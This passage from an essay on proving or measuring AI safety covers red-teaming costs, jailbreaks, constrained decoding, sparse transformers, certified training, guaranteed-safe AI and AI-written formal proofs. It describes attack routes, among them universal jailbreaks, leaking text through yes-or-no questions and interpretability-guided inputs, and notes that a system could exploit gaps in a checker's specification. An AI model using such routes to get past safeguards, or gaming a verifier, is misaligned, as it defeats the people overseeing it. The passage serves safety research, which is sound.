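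The same internal signals help a defender catch attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, and it worked almost as well as a separate filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the filter worked better than combining two separate filters, because the probe and the filter tended to make different mistakes. This is why the system in their table that used the least compute could also have the fewest vulnerabilities per query.

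### The cost of an attack

The strongest case for red-teaming is that it measures how much effort it takes to find a failure, which a certificate leaves out. Few defenders would worry about a harmful prompt that would take a thousand years of expert work to find. Banks similarly choose a safe by how long it would resist a burglar.

The research organisation FAR.AI ranks models by this cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its July tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Getting that help cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. All four might have failed a test of whether any harmful input exists, and that result would have hidden a difference that matters a great deal in practice.

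A successful attack can also leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to make a related point about projects with many steps. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as the best participant in the bounty did, the chance of getting one at all ten of ten independent steps is 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent. They present this only as an illustration, since real steps vary in difficulty and an attacker can retry the ones that fail.

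Red-teaming can establish an upper limit on the time needed to break a system, but no amount of it can establish the guaranteed minimum that a defender wants. If someone breaks a system in 30 hours, a person with those skills needs at most 30 hours to break it. But even after people have failed for 1,736 hours, the next person might still succeed in less than ten.

The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend 27 hours on it, but anyone who gets a copy can use it within minutes. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects a model only until someone publishes the method. After that, protection depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds. A company can update the filters on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. As automated attackers improve, finding a jailbreak may also take less time than it took human experts.

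An AI agent that works unsupervised for days may come across an input that leads it to do harm, even if no attacker searched for one. The risk of such failures depends on how often these inputs turn up in ordinary work, not on how hard it is for an attacker to find one.

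## Models and systems built to be checked

The methods described so far try to prove or measure something about a system without changing it. A developer could instead change the system to make the proof easy. The simplest change is to limit what the model can write, leaving its weights as they are.

### Restricting the output

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refunds and wants every output to have one of two forms:

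> REFUND, an eight-digit order number, and a whole number of pounds from 1 to 50
>
> ESCALATE

A grammar is a set of rules like this that determines exactly which strings are allowed. Constrained decoding enforces the grammar while the model writes. Before each token, a small program works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to an allowed string. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

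> new probability of t = p(t) / (total probability of all tokens in A), for each t in A

Once the model has written "REFUND 48120077 5", for example, it can only add a zero or stop, because any other digit would take the amount above 50.

The proof is by induction. The empty output can be extended to an allowed command, and every step preserves that property, so every finished output is an allowed command. If H marks exactly the strings outside the grammar as harmful, the claim holds for every prompt with ε = 0, whatever the model's weights. Engineers only need to verify the small program and make sure the payment software ignores commands cut off by a length limit.

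No prompt can make this system refund £5,000 in one command, but a customer who bought nothing might still prompt it to refund £50, even a hundred times. Capping the running total would stop the repeated refunds, but no grammar can distinguish a deserved refund from a fraudulent one, because the two commands can have the same form.

Free text is harder still, because any grammar that allows ordinary English also allows instructions in English for making a nerve agent. Even a model that can only answer "yes" or "no" can leak them. Someone could extract a 2,000-character text, stored at 8 bits per character, with 16,000 yes-or-no questions, provided the model answered them all correctly. A poorly designed grammar can also make a model less safe. For example, a grammar that allows only a list of ingredients blocks a refusal the model would otherwise have given.

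The guarantee can cover meaning when there are few enough outputs for people to read them all. A bank could have its model choose from 500 approved replies. If H depends only on the reply, staff can check all 500 and certify the system for every prompt. But a harmless reply may still be the wrong answer to a customer's question, and limiting the model to fixed replies removes most of its usefulness.

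### Weight-sparse transformers

Another option is to train models with simpler internals. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI so that most of their weights are exactly zero. After each training update, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training continues. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

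The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predict text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

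Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole text, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this description to predict two ways to fool the model. A very long list should dilute the average, so that the model closes a nested list with too few brackets. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average, so that the model uses too many. Both attacks worked, and diluting the average also fooled dense models of similar ability. Explaining a model's weights can therefore help red-teamers find inputs that cause failures.

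Ruling out every failure would take much more. The circuit for quotation marks uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter on other prompts, so a proof about all prompts would have to cover them too. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The test for a circuit was also fairly loose, since it allowed an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the other nodes is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model does.

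Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. If the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way, or to explain existing ones completely.

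Researchers have suggested studying one narrow part of a frontier model's behaviour, such as refusal or deception. A sparse model would learn to imitate the original, dense model on that behaviour, and "bridges" would translate between the two models' activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, and the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A certificate for the dense model would also need a bound on the errors in this translation.

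Later work has made sparse models easier to interpret but not much easier to scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models, though one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters that predict steps in formal proofs. In the sparsest, 90 per cent of the weights are zero, which leaves about 42 million non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still says interpretability becomes hard to preserve at tens of millions of non-zero weights.

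### Training for tight bounds

Developers can also train a network to be easier for a verifier to check, without making it easier for people to understand. Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1, computes 5x in one unit and 4x in another, and subtracts the second from the first to get x. Interval bound propagation treats the two units separately, so it allows any result from −4 to 5. If the network computed x directly, the bounds would be exactly 0 and 1.

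Certified training pushes networks towards the direct version. It calculates bounds on the network's output for each training example and penalises the worst output they allow, even if no real input produces it.

This lowers accuracy, because a network sometimes needs to subtract large, similar quantities to tell two pictures apart. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, good ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of the pictures correctly. Networks trained to be provably robust when each colour value can change by up to 8/255 of its range have typically classified about half correctly, with robustness proved for roughly a third of all the pictures.

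Such a large loss on a simple task makes the method unattractive for language models. The method would not close the embedding gap either, because tighter bounds around one prompt's embeddings still cover few other prompts.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe" AI, a family of approaches for certifying a whole system, including its effects on its surroundings. Each approach combines a world model of those surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer would have to supply this guarantee, as builders of other safety-critical systems do.

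A water tank shows how the components fit together. The tank holds 100 litres. Each minute an AI controller adds up to 10 litres, and users draw off up to 5. These facts are the world model, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. A simple monitor checks each decision:

> If level + inflow ≤ 100, add the water the controller asked for. Otherwise add none.

If the level is at most 100 litres now, it will still be at most 100 litres one minute later. By induction, the tank never overflows. The proof doesn't depend on the controller's weights, so it holds for a network of any size, even if an attacker chooses the network's inputs.

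However, the theorem is about the world model. If the sensor reads 2 litres too low, or rain gets into the tank, the real tank can overflow even though the proof is correct. The specification also leaves out other harms, such as letting the tank run dry.

### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and Dalrymple led it until Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA initially planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, hoping this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

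That plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped a competition to fund specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that work to software tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that companies might not make risky models openly available, which ARIA now calls falsified.

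The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is building open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write formal models and proofs. One research topic is neural certificates. For the tank, a suitable certificate is the spare capacity, 100 minus the level, which starts at zero or more and never becomes negative. People may be unable to write such a function by hand for a power grid, but a neural network might learn one. AI does the difficult search, and a small trusted program checks the result. The checker has to bound the learned function over every relevant state, so the method suits systems with a modest number of measurements better than it suits text prompts.

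ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. An earlier American programme is a good precedent. In it, formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Work on containing agents could produce certificates that hold for every prompt. If engineers prove that a sandbox gives an agent no way to reach the internet, no prompt can make the agent reach it, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes. This resembles constrained decoding, but it limits actions instead of text. Such a proof does not cover harmful answers that the agent gives to its own user. ARIA's programme has largely moved from guaranteeing what an AI system does in the world to verifying the software that AI systems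 write and the software that surrounds them.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Critics of guaranteed safety argue that proofs apply to symbols, while the worst threats involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this ruled out only certain internal faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave most of the risk.

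Critics add that biology and human behaviour are far too complicated to model precisely. In 2022 a leading simulation reproduced 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complex. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, we would have to predict reliably what it does in a human body, and we would need detailed data about the body's starting state, which nobody knows how to collect.

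Supporters reply that a DNA synthesiser could carry a proof that it never makes anything on a list of known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. They add that engineers can design new systems with a proof in mind rather than verify arbitrary ones. This reply is strong for the tank and for seL4, but weaker for a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

The same problem arises within software, where precise models do exist. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server is much harder, because each message it sends might look harmless, and the proof would need to cover every flaw in every machine that might receive one.

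The objection about physics is weaker for language models than it first seems. A network is already a mathematical object, so a claim about which strings it can produce needs no model of biology. The objection still applies when H depends on what readers do with an answer. Supporters are therefore right about narrow properties of well-designed systems, but nobody has shown how to extend proofs of those properties to the broad harms that companies worry about most.

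Critics also ask how anyone could know that a proof applies to the model they are using. A chatbot's customers see only replies from a remote server, which may not be running the certified weights. Ammann suggests that cryptographic proofs and secure hardware could help, but says both need further work for this purpose.

### Proofs written by AI

Supporters expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and some cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Those forecasts have held up well. The main evidence comes from formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical argument so that a computer can check every step. The language Lean checks proofs with a small trusted program called a kernel, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

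Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude wrote its 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, largely autonomously in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had received £1 million for a five-year project on the same theorem, and one of its goals was a less complete proof. He reports in *FLT* (2026), on his Xena blog, that the proof from Anthropic passed his checks. That proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's entire mathematics library, even on a machine with 96 processor cores.

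Two months later, 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). They used a third as many tokens as the first proof took, and their proof was a seventh as long. People had given them a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence outline of the approach, and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

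An even longer proof followed in October, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original argument runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Earlier, 15 people spent six years formalising one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to a 2026 report by the Chinese news site 科学网.

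Axiom's agents also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published work. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different argument.

Human effort is therefore no longer the main obstacle to very long formal proofs. Agents could write the mathematical part of a Max-of-K proof for each new kind of network, which researchers wrote by hand. They could also write network verifiers and prove them correct, accounting for rounding errors. This would address the wrong verdicts that some tools gave in the annual verification competition.

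### What cheap proofs leave undone

The proof assistant Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Mathematicians had long agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a chatbot's answer to be harmful.

A small mistake in a statement can make it false or too easy to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is false without the word "positive", because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If X is mistakenly defined so that it contains no prompts, the claim that every prompt in X is safe is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

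Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so people will need better ways to audit those specifications and assumptions. AI can help by drafting definitions and finding awkward cases, but it can't settle disagreements about what a model should be allowed to say. ARIA points out that a proof checker would be harder for AI systems to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. But a system trained to satisfy the checker could still exploit anything the specification leaves out.

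A statement also has to be true before it can be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem had an accepted proof for three decades before Claude formalised it, but the claim that a current chatbot has no harmful input is probably false, given how often red-teamers have found such inputs. A better prover can't prove a false claim, although its failed attempts might help locate a harmful prompt. Developers would first have to build a model for which the claim is true.

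Even then, the proof might be impossibly long. A few deep ideas explain why Fermat's theorem holds for all whole numbers, but the safety of a trained network may depend on the exact values of a huge number of weights. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes, about a thousand times as much as Axiom's whole proof, which takes up about 2 gigabytes at 50 characters per line. Specifying the network would also take far more data than writing out the classification of finite simple groups.

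A network's size alone doesn't rule out a proof, since a program can read the weights from a file and a proof can establish that the program is correct. But if the network contains many small, patternless errors, as the Max-of-K models do, the program may need an enormous amount of computation to show that they cancel. And if NP differs from coNP, some safe networks have no short proof for even a better prover to find.

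Nobody knows whether a safe language model would be one of these networks. People may be poor judges of how short a proof can be, since the second formal proof of Fermat's theorem was only a seventh as long as the first. AI provers might find short arguments about trained networks that people have missed. Designers could also use them while building a model, changing it wherever the proof got stuck. Weight-sparse transformers and certified training are early versions of that approach, but both currently lose too much performance or need too much compute for frontier models.
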